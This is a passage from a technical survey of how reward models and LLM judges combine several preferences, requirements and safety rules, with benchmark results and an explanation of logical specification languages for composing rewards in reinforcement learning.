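This gives 3,125 possible profiles. The benchmark assigns four of them to each original prompt and measures the distance between profiles by adding up their differences in level. The stated minimum is 8 steps out of a possible 20. Seven language models wrote the responses. For each response, a model then wrote a new prompt describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four, ideally without naming the traits. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so an instance contains 12 prompts and four responses.

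In an example about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt comes from someone preparing documents for a criminal case, and the intended response is highly formal, terse and strictly objective. Another comes from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers, and the intended response is casual, wordy and free of technical terms. For mathematics and code, the researchers checked that all four responses were correct, so only their style should matter.

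The benchmark covers 24 reward models. It measures how often a model ranks the intended response above one competitor, how often it ranks that response first of four, and how often it gives the same complete ranking for all three wordings of a request.

| Model | Method | Pairs | First of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
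| Qwen3-235B | Generative, ranks all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Generative, ranks all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Generative, probability of "Yes" | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B | Generative, scores from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| Random ranking | | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best scalar model and the best generative model were about equally accurate, although the generative one is roughly 30 times as large. The scalar model was far more consistent across paraphrases. Implicit reward models were the least accurate of the three types. The two tested ranked the intended response first only 30% and 31% of the time, while a scalar model trained from the same Llama 3.1 model as one of them reached 39%.

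Consistency scores in the fifties and sixties are not necessarily a good sign, however. The two implicit models gave the same ranking 56% and 59% of the time, but their choices were little better than chance. A model that ignores the user's situation altogether will be perfectly consistent, because changing the situation doesn't affect its ranking.

The setup also put the generative models at a disadvantage. Their instructions listed relevance, accuracy and helpfulness as criteria, but not style or the user's needs. When a model had to rank all four responses, the program shuffled them each time, so some of the inconsistency may come from the order of the responses rather than the paraphrase. The benchmark counts a tie as an error, so models that gave whole-number scores could do worse than chance, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did when it got 30% of pairs right.

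Ranking the right response first among four requires getting three comparisons right. If each had an independent 70% chance of being right, the model would get all three right 34% of the time. The drop from 70% on pairs to 49% on four responses therefore does not by itself show that larger choices are especially hard.

It is less clear whether these scores measure how well models combine preferences. A model could fail because it misread the situation, misjudged a trait, or combined the traits badly, and RMGAP has no single-trait tests to separate these causes. A model could also succeed without combining any traits. The responses for the court documents and the teenagers differ on all five traits, so a model can tell them apart by any one trait. Length alone is a strong clue, since responses written to be terse average 528 tokens and those written to be verbose average 1,117.

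Profiles that are closer together would make a better test. The armed robbery example includes two that are only 6 steps apart, despite the stated minimum. Both are wordy, rigorously organized and free of technical language, and they differ only in formality and objectivity. A benchmark could offer four responses that are formal and brief, formal and long, casual and brief, and casual and long. If the user wants a formal, brief answer, a model that uses only formality would have to guess between the two formal responses and would be right half the time. A score well above 50% would therefore show that a model uses both traits.

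### Safety policies with adjustable rules

In *RewardAnything*, a principle can combine criteria in any way that a sentence can express. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower format. Its model reads a safety policy, a list of rules that a developer can add, remove, tighten or loosen. A response is unsafe if it violates any rule, so safety is a conjunction of all the rules. A game studio's policy, for example, might allow blood and fighting but prohibit severed limbs.

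When the rule for combining preferences is set in advance, training data for new combinations is easy to produce because no person has to judge them. Jiang and colleagues start with a conversation and the rules it violates. They remove rules at random and have a reasoning model invent one new rule that the response breaks and one that it doesn't. They then add one, both or neither to the remaining rules, and label the response unsafe if it breaks any rule on the final list.

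They also train the model on stricter and looser versions of the same rule, so that it learns to give a response a higher safety score under the looser version. The language models that write these versions make mistakes, so a pair enters the training data only if a statistical test shows that the stricter version catches more than 95% of what the looser one catches.

The model, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did well on policies not in its training data. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed violations, was 94.6% on CoSApien, a benchmark with policies for settings such as a game studio and a public prosecutor's office. Without the training on altered lists of rules, it was 81.5%. On DynaBench, which has longer policies, the model scored 75.8% with that training and 69.2% without it. Those policies were too long for the model, so Jiang and colleagues gave it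 only the 20 rules most relevant to each conversation. We can therefore learn little from the DynaBench result about whether the model can apply a long list of rules at once.

Two further experiments show that the model does not always treat a policy as a list of independent rules. In the first, each response violated a single rule, and the model called 84.3% of them unsafe when given the full policy. Deleting the violated rule should have made the responses safe, but the rate fell by only 12.5 percentage points. Replacing the rule with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a remaining bias toward common safety norms. If the library removed "avoid medical advice" from a similar policy, the model might go on penalizing medical advice until the policy explicitly allowed it.

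The second experiment put a prohibition and a permission for the same content into one policy. Across 599 responses, the model classified 91% as unsafe with the prohibition alone, 2% with the permission alone and 27% with both. Among topics with at least ten responses, the rate with both ranged from 9% for privacy violations to 83% for financial crime. Under the rule that any violation makes a response unsafe, adding the permission to the prohibition should not have changed the rate. However, a person might reasonably read the permission as cancelling the prohibition, so the policy's wording does not determine which answer is correct.

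Jiang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B using the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score as the reward. With an online reinforcement learning method, their reward model produced the highest combined results for all five policies they report. The responses were less safe than when the original Llama model was the safety judge, but they were helpful enough to score higher overall. The written policy determined how the safety rules combined with each other, while multiplying the scores still let safety and helpfulness compensate for each other.

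### Whether the tested combinations were new

None of these studies reports testing combinations of preferences that were left out of training while the individual preferences were included. Pitis and colleagues separated training from testing by prompt. *RMGAP* tests already trained reward models without checking which style combinations occurred in their training data. Yu and colleagues kept their test principles separate from training, but a new principle can still describe a combination of qualities that the training data covered. For example, the wording "concise and free of jargon" may be new even if the training data often asked for short answers in plain language.

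Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing generalization to new combinations. They changed the list of rules during training and tested the model on policies from other sources. But those policies contained new rules as well as new combinations, and an error could come from either. The underlying language models had also been trained on many instructions with several requirements before reward training. An experimenter can keep a combination out of the reward training, but usually can't know whether it appeared in the earlier training data.

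The method for altering policies would make the held-out test described earlier fairly easy to run. Training policies could include a rule about privacy or a rule about violence, but never both, while other pairs of rules appeared together freely. The test would need responses that violate only one of the two rules, because a model that detects only one violation can still correctly reject a response that violates both.

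## How well judges handle several requirements at once

If a judge model assesses each of six requirements correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). With ten requirements, the figure is about 60%. A low score on a combination may therefore come from errors on individual requirements alone, and only a score below this baseline suggests that the judge has extra trouble with the combination.

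The 74% figure assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the Boole–Fréchet bounds described earlier imply that six verdicts, each right 95% of the time, are all right between 70% and 95% of the time. The joint score is 95% if the errors always fall on the same responses and 70% if no response ever gets two errors. Since 74% is close to the lower limit, clustered errors can raise the joint score a lot, but spreading errors out can lower it only slightly.

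The 95% figure is realistic for easy cases. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested four judge models on answers that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had written to either follow or break a single requirement, such as writing entirely in capital letters. The judges classified 91.5% to 94.9% of the answers correctly. GPT-oss-120B caught 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers meant to comply. At that rate, a response that meets six requirements would pass all six checks only 47% of the time. Some of GPT-oss-120B's rejections may have been correct, because the researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand.

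Judges do worse on material that is harder to assess. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared recent judges with human verdicts on yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were right 70% to 80% of the time. If a judge had an independent 80% chance of being right on each of six criteria, it would get all six right only 26% of the time.

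### Whether failures cluster

The best direct test of independence used models that answer requests rather than judge answers. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations of four to ten user turns that contained one, two or three format requirements, such as making the last word of each sentence the first word of the next. A program checked each final response, so a judge's mistakes could not affect the result.

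The 14 models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, two sizes of Gemma 4, Qwen3 32B, four Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.6 27B. On average, they solved 33.5% of tasks with one requirement, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three.

If failures were independent, a model that satisfies a share q of individual requirements would satisfy all k requirements in a task with probability qᵏ. Every model did better than this, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two requirements and 6.0 points with three. These gains are large relative to the predicted rates. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 42.3% of the individual requirements in three-requirement tasks, so it would have solved 7.6% of those tasks if its failures were independent, but it solved 15.3%.

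Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to some tasks making every requirement hard to satisfy. Their selection of tasks may also have contributed. They kept a task only if a strong model met all its requirements in at least one of eight attempts, which removed many combinations of conflicting requirements.

A second set of tasks does use judges, for requirements that a program cannot easily check, such as keeping a persona. Each task has 6.8 requirements on average. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B judged the same responses, and any two of them agreed on 93% to 95% of individual items. Each judge passed about 90% of the items, so much of this agreement could have come from chance. The judges differed on the share of responses that met every requirement, which was 68.1% according to Claude, 64.3% according to GPT-OSS and 61.2% according to GPT-5.5. They still ranked the 14 models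 in almost the same order.

### Judging several criteria for the same pair

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected a separate human verdict on each criterion, whereas *RMGAP* tested only whole style profiles. The benchmark has 1,425 of these verdicts across 425 prompts, each with an image, a question and two responses. For open-ended questions, the criteria are completeness, use of visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning problems, they include logic, exploration of alternatives and conciseness.

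The benchmark reports three measures besides accuracy on each criterion:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts for which the judge is right on every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity covers prompts where people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. It is the share of these prompts for which the judge also splits its verdict on at least one such pair of criteria, even if it picks the wrong response for each.
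- The conflict matching rate is the share of all such pairs of criteria for which the judge gets both verdicts right.

A judge that ignores the criterion and always picks the same response would score zero on the last two measures. A judge that flips a coin for each criterion would match 25% of conflicts.

Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models, asking about one criterion at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest pluralistic accuracy, the share of prompts for which a model judges every criterion correctly. It scored 32.78% on open-ended questions and 53.17% on reasoning problems, slightly more than its accuracy on single criteria would predict. For open-ended questions, which have about 3.3 criteria per prompt, it judged 69.7% of single criteria correctly, so it would score about 30% if its errors were independent. For reasoning problems, the same calculation with 80.9% accuracy gives about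 49%. Errors on single criteria are therefore enough to explain both scores.

Conflicts show a problem that pluralistic accuracy hides. If o4-mini's errors on open-ended questions were independent and equally common everywhere, it would match about 49% of conflicts, but it matched 43.1%. GPT-5 would match 47% and matched 38.5%. Some smaller models did worse than coin flips:

| Judge, open-ended questions | Single criteria right | All criteria right | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts matched |
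|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 32.8% | 64.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 29.8% | 62.6% | 38.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1% | 30.4% | 64.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training as a judge | 54.4% | 9.4% | 36.1% | 17.3% |
| R1-Reward | 55.8% | 17.7% | 45.6% | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7% | 18.4% | 39.3% | 18.0% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 8.4% |

The last three models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained as judges, mainly on overall preferences. This training roughly doubled their pluralistic accuracy on open-ended questions but raised accuracy on single criteria by only about one point. UnifiedReward became much less likely to give different verdicts for different criteria. About a third of the open-ended prompts have no conflict, where a judge can be right on every criterion by choosing the better response and repeating that verdict. On reasoning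 problems, all three judges matched fewer conflicts than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. The only consistent improvement was on visual detail.

These percentages would probably be higher on ordinary responses. Xiong and colleagues discarded every pair of responses where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about the overall winner, and then favored prompts with conflicts. They also tested those three models as judges, so the selection may have put those models at a disadvantage.

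### Separate verdicts and joint verdicts

Xiong and colleagues also asked four judges to assess all the criteria in one prompt and told them to treat each criterion independently. This comes close to isolating composition error, because each judge assesses the same responses on the same criteria, first separately and then together.

In one example, the user asks for a man's age within a single decade and a description of his hair. The first response gives a single decade but invents details about old-fashioned clothing. The second has no invented details, but its age range spans two decades. When o4-mini assessed the criteria separately, it correctly rated the first response higher on completeness and the second higher on factual accuracy. When it assessed them together, it rated the first higher on both and counted the imprecise age against the second response's accuracy.

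| Judge | Conflicts matched, open-ended: separate | Together | Conflicts matched, reasoning: separate | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.9% | 26.4% | 55.2% | 34.5% |
| o4-mini | 43.1% | 40.1% | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 41.1% | 52.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 43.5% | 56.6% | 61.6% |

Trade-off sensitivity fell in seven of the eight comparisons, so joint judging usually made the verdicts more alike. However, GPT-5 improved on both kinds of question, and o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy on open-ended questions rose to 36.8%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, declined the most.

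Psychologists call this spillover from one criterion to another a halo effect, and human raters show it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that judge models show more of it than trained people do. It leaves the question open because the measure depends heavily on calibration. The halo effect measured for the same human raters was between 0.00 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another.

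Rao and Callison-Burch ran three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. They reached the same main conclusions with both methods. Those conclusions are about whether cheaper classifiers can replace the judges, so they don't rule out halo effects on particular criteria.

### Checklists and overall comparisons

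Separate verdicts on each requirement still have to be combined into one ranking. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 requirements each. Sixteen language models wrote the responses, with all responses to a given instruction coming from the same model. People checked most of the responses against every requirement.

Requirements can be combined in several ways. An And structure requires several things of the same output, such as a brief answer with sources. A Chain sets tasks in order, such as summarizing an article and then translating the summary. A Selection makes the task depend on a condition, such as referring the user to a doctor if the question is medical and answering directly otherwise. Judges verified Chain and Selection requirements less accurately than single requirements or And structures.

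Wen and colleagues count one response as better than another only if it does at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. In the library example, a brief answer with sources ranks above an equally brief one without sources. The benchmark leaves out the pair of a brief answer without sources and a long answer with sources, because the definition doesn't rank them. Any weighted sum with positive weights would rank the remaining pairs the same way, so a judge cannot lose points for using the wrong weights. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how judges handle trade-offs between requirements.

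The judges evaluated responses in two ways. In the checklist method, the judge received the list of requirements and gave a yes-or-no verdict on each in a single pass. A formula then scored the response by the share of requirements judged satisfied. This formula always ranks the better response first if the verdicts are correct, so every ranking error with this method comes from a wrong verdict. In the overall method, the judge compared two responses at a time without a checklist, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. Dedicated reward models could use only the overall method, though some score each response separately instead of comparing pairs.

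The results are Kendall rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ranking and 0 is chance. With the checklist, Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.609 and people reached 0.755. If there were no ties, Gemini-3-Pro would have ordered 80% of pairs correctly and people 88%. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 0.133. Comparing it with people is unfair because it did not have the checklist, but Gemini-3-Flash, the best general model without the checklist, reached 0.513.

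All nine general models for which Wen and colleagues report both methods in their main results did better on average with the checklist. A breakdown by type of instruction suggests why:

| Judge | One message: checklist | Overall | Several turns: checklist | Overall | System prompt: checklist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 | 0.589 | 0.599 | 0.460 | 0.555 | 0.489 |
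| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 | 0.521 | 0.510 | 0.438 | 0.523 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.257 | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.428 | 0.263 | 0.409 | 0.189 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.202 | 0.098 | 0.214 | 0.127 | 0.296 | −0.062 |

When all the requirements were in one message, the checklist gave Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 little or no advantage. It helped when the requirements came from earlier turns or from a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. This supports Wen and colleagues' explanation that judges have trouble finding the requirements in a complex instruction, since a checklist lists them for the judge. The weaker judges benefited even with a single message, so they may also have trouble keeping track of several requirements or combining them. Wen and colleagues took some checklists from existing benchmarks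 and had language models write the rest, and people then corrected them.

The advantage of checklists mostly disappeared in best-of-n selection. Twelve general models each picked the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, and eight of the 12 models chose better responses with the overall method than with the checklist. GPT-5-mini's choices satisfied 85.7% of requirements with the overall method and 83.8% with the checklist. One possible reason is that several responses can get the same checklist score, and Wen and colleagues used the average quality of tied responses. The differences are also small. Even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose overall rankings had zero correlation with human rankings, chose responses that satisfied 79.6% of requirements.

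Neither IF-RewardBench nor Multi-Crit controls which combinations a judge saw during training, so neither tests held-out combinations.

### When system and user prompts conflict

About a fifth of the IF-RewardBench instructions with system prompts come from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request and should take priority when it does. Under the overall method, 14 of 16 judges ranked responses to these instructions worse than chance. The correlations were −0.568 for GLM-4.6, −0.489 for Skywork's reward model, and −0.474 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) had positive correlations.

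Random verification errors would push these correlations toward zero. Strongly negative correlations mean that the judges consistently favored the wrong responses. Wen and colleagues found that the judges tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and violated the system prompt. Such a judge may correctly recognize which prompt each response follows but put the user's prompt above the system prompt. The tasks had at most three requirements and two turns, so the number of requirements cannot explain the failure.

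### Missed violations

Responses in these benchmarks satisfy most requirements, so a judge can look accurate while missing many violations. In IF-RewardBench, responses satisfied 74.6% of requirements. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score was 0.909 for satisfied requirements and 0.681 for violated ones, while people scored 0.923 and 0.744. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.840 and 0.251. If a judge misses the one violation that separates two responses, it gives them equal scores even if it judges every other requirement correctly.

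*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests judges with a third label, "partial", for requirements that a response meets only in part. It covers 141 instructions and 653 requirements, of which human annotators labeled 555 "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". Always answering "yes" would therefore be 85.0% accurate. Only three of the 11 configurations tested did better than that, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%.

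The average F1 score across the three labels, which gives each label equal weight, shows that the judges were still useful. A judge that always says "yes" would score about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.637, although its accuracy was only 82.8%. The other judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

When Lee and colleagues examined representative judges label by label, all of them did worst on "partial" cases, which they labeled "yes" more often than "partial". Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in rubric training, where judges often gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. Breaking criteria into smaller parts might help, but it also lengthens the list and gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

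Lee and colleagues also ran each judge five times on the same input. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict on 2.9% of requirements, and Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. Instability did not grow with the number of requirements, and for most judges it was highest on instructions with only two, possibly because longer lists divide the task more clearly.

### Training and voting

Training judges on single requirements may work better than training them on overall preferences. *IF-CRITIC* trains a judge model on written assessments of each requirement in a checklist, and the model outperformed o4-mini and Gemini-3-Pro at evaluating instruction following. Its scores can also serve as training rewards, a use covered in a later section.

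Another option is to run a judge several times and take the majority verdict, which reduces random mistakes but not those the judge makes every time. Voting raised o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy on Multi-Crit from 32.8% to 37.1% on open-ended questions and from 53.2% to 57.9% on reasoning problems. On IF-RewardBench, it raised GLM-4.6's checklist correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, with no further improvement beyond five runs.

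Adding judges from other companies may not remove the remaining mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch took the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written judgments, and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same criteria. The LLM judges had given the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also made those errors.

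## Logical languages for specifying combined rewards

A person can write a combination of preferences as a formula in a formal language. Every operator in the formula has a fixed meaning, which removes the guesswork of having a judge model interpret written instructions. A program called a compiler then turns the formula into a reward. A new combination needs no training data because its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts.

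Most of this research concerns robots and simple games, where a reward scores a whole sequence of states and the order of events matters. Order can also matter for an assistant. A user might want it to ask a clarifying question and then answer, without giving medical advice at any point.

### SPECTRL

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced SPECTRL, a small language for robot tasks. Its basic units are atomic predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of a single state, such as whether the robot is near a certain point. Users define the predicates themselves and can join them with AND and OR. Four constructs then build tasks out of predicates:

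- "achieve b" means that the robot reaches some state where b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" means that it completes task φ and b is true in every state along the way.
- "φ₁; φ₂" means that it completes φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means that it completes at least one of the two.

The assistant's task would be "(achieve clarifying question; achieve answer) ensuring no medical advice". The language can also express the library's conditional rule about citations and brevity as "(advice AND cited) OR (no advice AND brief)". The language has no NOT operator, so the user has to define "no advice" as a separate predicate. It also can't express weighted trade-offs, such as how many extra words a source is worth. Priorities need extensions of such languages, which the next section covers.

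A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would be correct, but a robot that learns by trial and error might never stumble on a success. SPECTRL therefore also gives each predicate a number, which is positive exactly when the predicate is true. For "reach q" it is 1 minus the distance to q, and for "avoid O" it is the distance to the obstacle O. Fixed rules combine the numbers:

| Construct | Value |
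|---|---|
| b₁ AND b₂ | The lower of the two values |
| b₁ OR b₂ | The higher of the two values |
| achieve b | The highest value of b in any state |
| φ ensuring b | The lowest of φ's value and b's value in every state |
| φ₁; φ₂ | The lower of the two values, with the sequence split where this is highest |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | The higher of the two values |

The result is positive exactly when the sequence satisfies the specification. These values share a zero point, unlike the scores of separately trained reward models, so the compiler can safely take their minimum.

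### Compiling one specification

Suppose a drone should fly to q, take a photograph and return to its owner at p, without hitting a building O or running out of fuel:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O AND fuel > 0)

The drone's position does not reveal whether it should now head for q or for p. The compiler therefore builds a task monitor, an automaton whose states record which parts of the task are complete. It also has registers, which are variables that store numbers. The compiler works through the formula piece by piece:

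1. "Reach q" becomes two states, before and after q. On the way from one to the other, register x₁ stores 1 minus the distance to q.
2. "Reach p" becomes a similar pair of states with register x₂.
3. The semicolon connects the end of the first pair to the start of the second.
4. "Ensuring" adds registers x₃ and x₄, which keep the shortest distance to the building and the lowest fuel level so far.
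5. In the final state, the reward is the minimum of the four registers.

If the drone passes 0.2 from q, ends 0.4 from p, never comes closer than 0.5 to the building and always has at least 1.5 units of fuel, the registers hold 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.5, and the reward is 0.5. If it touches the building, x₃ drops to 0, and high values in the other registers cannot make up for it.

The choice of units can still affect how successful flights rank. If the user measured fuel in units ten times as large, x₄ would be 0.15 and so would the reward. The flight would still count as a success, but it could rank below successful flights it had outranked before.

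Flights that never reach the final state also need rewards that differ from one another, or the drone could not learn from them. The compiler ranks these flights first by how many stages they completed and then by how close they came to the next one. If closeness can contribute between −10 and 10 points, each further stage adds 20 points, so a flight that completed more stages never scores lower than one that completed fewer. Completed flights keep their original rewards and always score higher than incomplete ones.

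Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven specifications for a simulated robot, with up to five targets in sequence. Success rates came close to 100% in every training run for five of the specifications, and in four of five runs for the two longest. A rival method, TLTL, used the minimum-and-maximum score directly as the reward but gave the policy no memory. Although this reward described the task correctly, TLTL did poorly on the three longest sequences because the right move from a given position depends on which targets the robot has already visited.

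### Reward machines and linear temporal logic

A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, is also an automaton that tracks progress, with a separate reward function in each state. A reward machine for delivering coffee to an office could have the states "no coffee", "carrying coffee" and "delivered", and give a reward of 1 when it reaches "delivered". Unlike in SPECTRL, the user designs the automaton by hand, and it cannot store quantities such as the shortest distance to an obstacle.

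Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is a more general language. It adds temporal operators to AND, OR and NOT. "F a" means that a is true at some point, "G a" means that a is always true, and "a U b" means that b eventually becomes true and a stays true until then.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, use the formula ¬a U b as an example, where ¬ means NOT. If a is "answers" and b is "asks a clarifying question", it forbids the assistant to answer before it has asked. The formula corresponds to an automaton with three states:

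| Current state | Neither a nor b | a without b | b, with or without a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Failed | Done |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The accepting state is "done", and one visit is enough because the automaton never leaves it. Requiring infinitely many visits matters for tasks that never end, such as patrolling two zones while staying out of a third.

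A program can derive a reward from such an automaton, for example by giving 1 for entering "Done". But Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* that reward machines generated from temporal formulas give sparse rewards, which are hard to learn from.

### The Boolean task algebra

With SPECTRL, a robot still has to train again for every new specification. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under some conditions an agent can combine what it has already learned and perform the new task at once. Their guarantee assumes that:

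- all tasks take place in the same environment, with the same possible actions;
- every action has a predictable result;
- each task ends when the agent stops at a goal, and the tasks differ only in the rewards at the goals.

For the tasks to obey all the laws of Boolean logic, each goal must also pay one of just two amounts, high or low.

An agent usually learns a value function Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. This is not enough for combining tasks, because it reflects only the best goal for each task, and the best goal for two tasks together may be a different one. The algebra therefore uses an extended value function Q(s, g, a), which gives the value of taking action a when heading for goal g, with a large penalty for stopping at any other goal. The rules are

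Q(A AND B) = min(Q(A), Q(B))

Q(A OR B) = max(Q(A), Q(B))

Q(NOT A) = Q(all) + Q(none) − Q(A)

where "all" is the task in which every goal pays the high amount and "none" is the task in which every goal pays the low amount. The agent looks for the goal and action with the highest combined value.

One of the test environments was a grid with four rooms and a goal in the center of each. Every step costs 0.1, a wanted goal pays 2, and an unwanted one pays −0.1. The agent learns the tasks "top" (stop in either upper room) and "left" (stop in either left-hand room). Suppose it starts in the bottom right room, at these distances from the goals:

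| Goal | Steps | All | None | Top | Left | Top AND left | Average of top and left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 20 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top right | 8 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.15 |
| Bottom left | 10 | 1.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 | −0.05 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

For "top AND left", the highest value is 0.0, so the agent walks to the top left room, the only one that satisfies both conditions. For "top OR left", it goes to the top right room, which has a value of 1.2. For "NOT top", the value of the bottom right room is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8, so the agent stays there.

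Earlier methods approximated AND by averaging. In this example, averaging sends the agent to the top right room, where a short walk makes up for satisfying only one of the two tasks. Taking the minimum prevents this, but step penalties can still cause a similar failure. If the top left goal were 24 steps away, its value would be −0.4, and the agent would stop in the bottom right room, which satisfies neither task. The formula for AND would still be exact, but a reward of 2 would be too small to justify the walk.

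With K base tasks, the algebra can express up to 2^(2^K) different tasks, so the two base tasks were enough for 16. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent on images from a video game, first to collect blue objects and then to collect squares. Without more training, it could collect objects that were blue or square, both, or only one of the two. In further tests, they made some movements random, added rewards along the way and let tasks end at different goals. The resulting policies were still optimal or close to optimal for most combinations.

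These are tests on held-out combinations, since the agent never trained on the task "collect blue squares". But it had practiced reaching every object, including the blue squares, during both base tasks, so the combined task required no new behavior.

The algebra also specifies only where the agent stops. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) point out in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that it therefore cannot express avoidance. Under the original rules, an agent can satisfy "C and not A" even if it walks through A on its way to C. Similarly, an assistant could give medical advice mid-conversation and still satisfy "no medical advice" if the conversation ended without any.

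Leahy and colleagues offer two stricter readings of "not". Under one, the agent passes through as few unwanted regions as possible, whichever they are. Under the other, its priority is to avoid the regions the user has named as bad, even if that means a long detour. Both use a hierarchy of penalties, each larger than the last by a factor that sets how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid a bad region. The user has to choose between the readings, since "not" could mean either.

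### Two tasks are enough

In the table for the four rooms, every number under "top" and "left" also appears in the same row under "all" or "none". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this always happens when actions have predictable results and each goal gives one of two rewards. The route to a goal is the same in every task, so the value of heading there depends only on whether the task rewards that goal.

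An agent therefore needs to learn only "all" and "none", however many goals there are. The original method also trained base tasks, whose number grew logarithmically with the number of goals, but these are redundant. To combine "top" and "left", a program can take the goals that appear on both lists, which leaves only the top left room. It then looks up the values for that goal in the "all" column and the values for the other goals in the "none" column.

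The experimental results were consistent with the proof. In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both methods reached the optimal policy, and the simpler one needed less training. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per value function but more in total, and reached about the same return. The simpler method also sped up Skill Machines, a 2024 system that uses reward machines to chain Boolean tasks into temporal ones, without changing its success rate.

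These combinations need no extra training because the assumptions reduce each task to a list of acceptable endings, leaving no trade-off or interaction between preferences to learn.

The method can fail when actions have random outcomes, as a counterexample from Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof shows. Its simplest version has two goals, A and B, and three actions. The first action always leads to A and has a penalty of 0.5. The second always leads to B and has the same penalty. The third leads to A or B with equal probability and has a penalty of 0.125. Reaching a wanted goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching an unwanted one gives 0.

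| Task | Go to A | Go to B | Go to either at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reach B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
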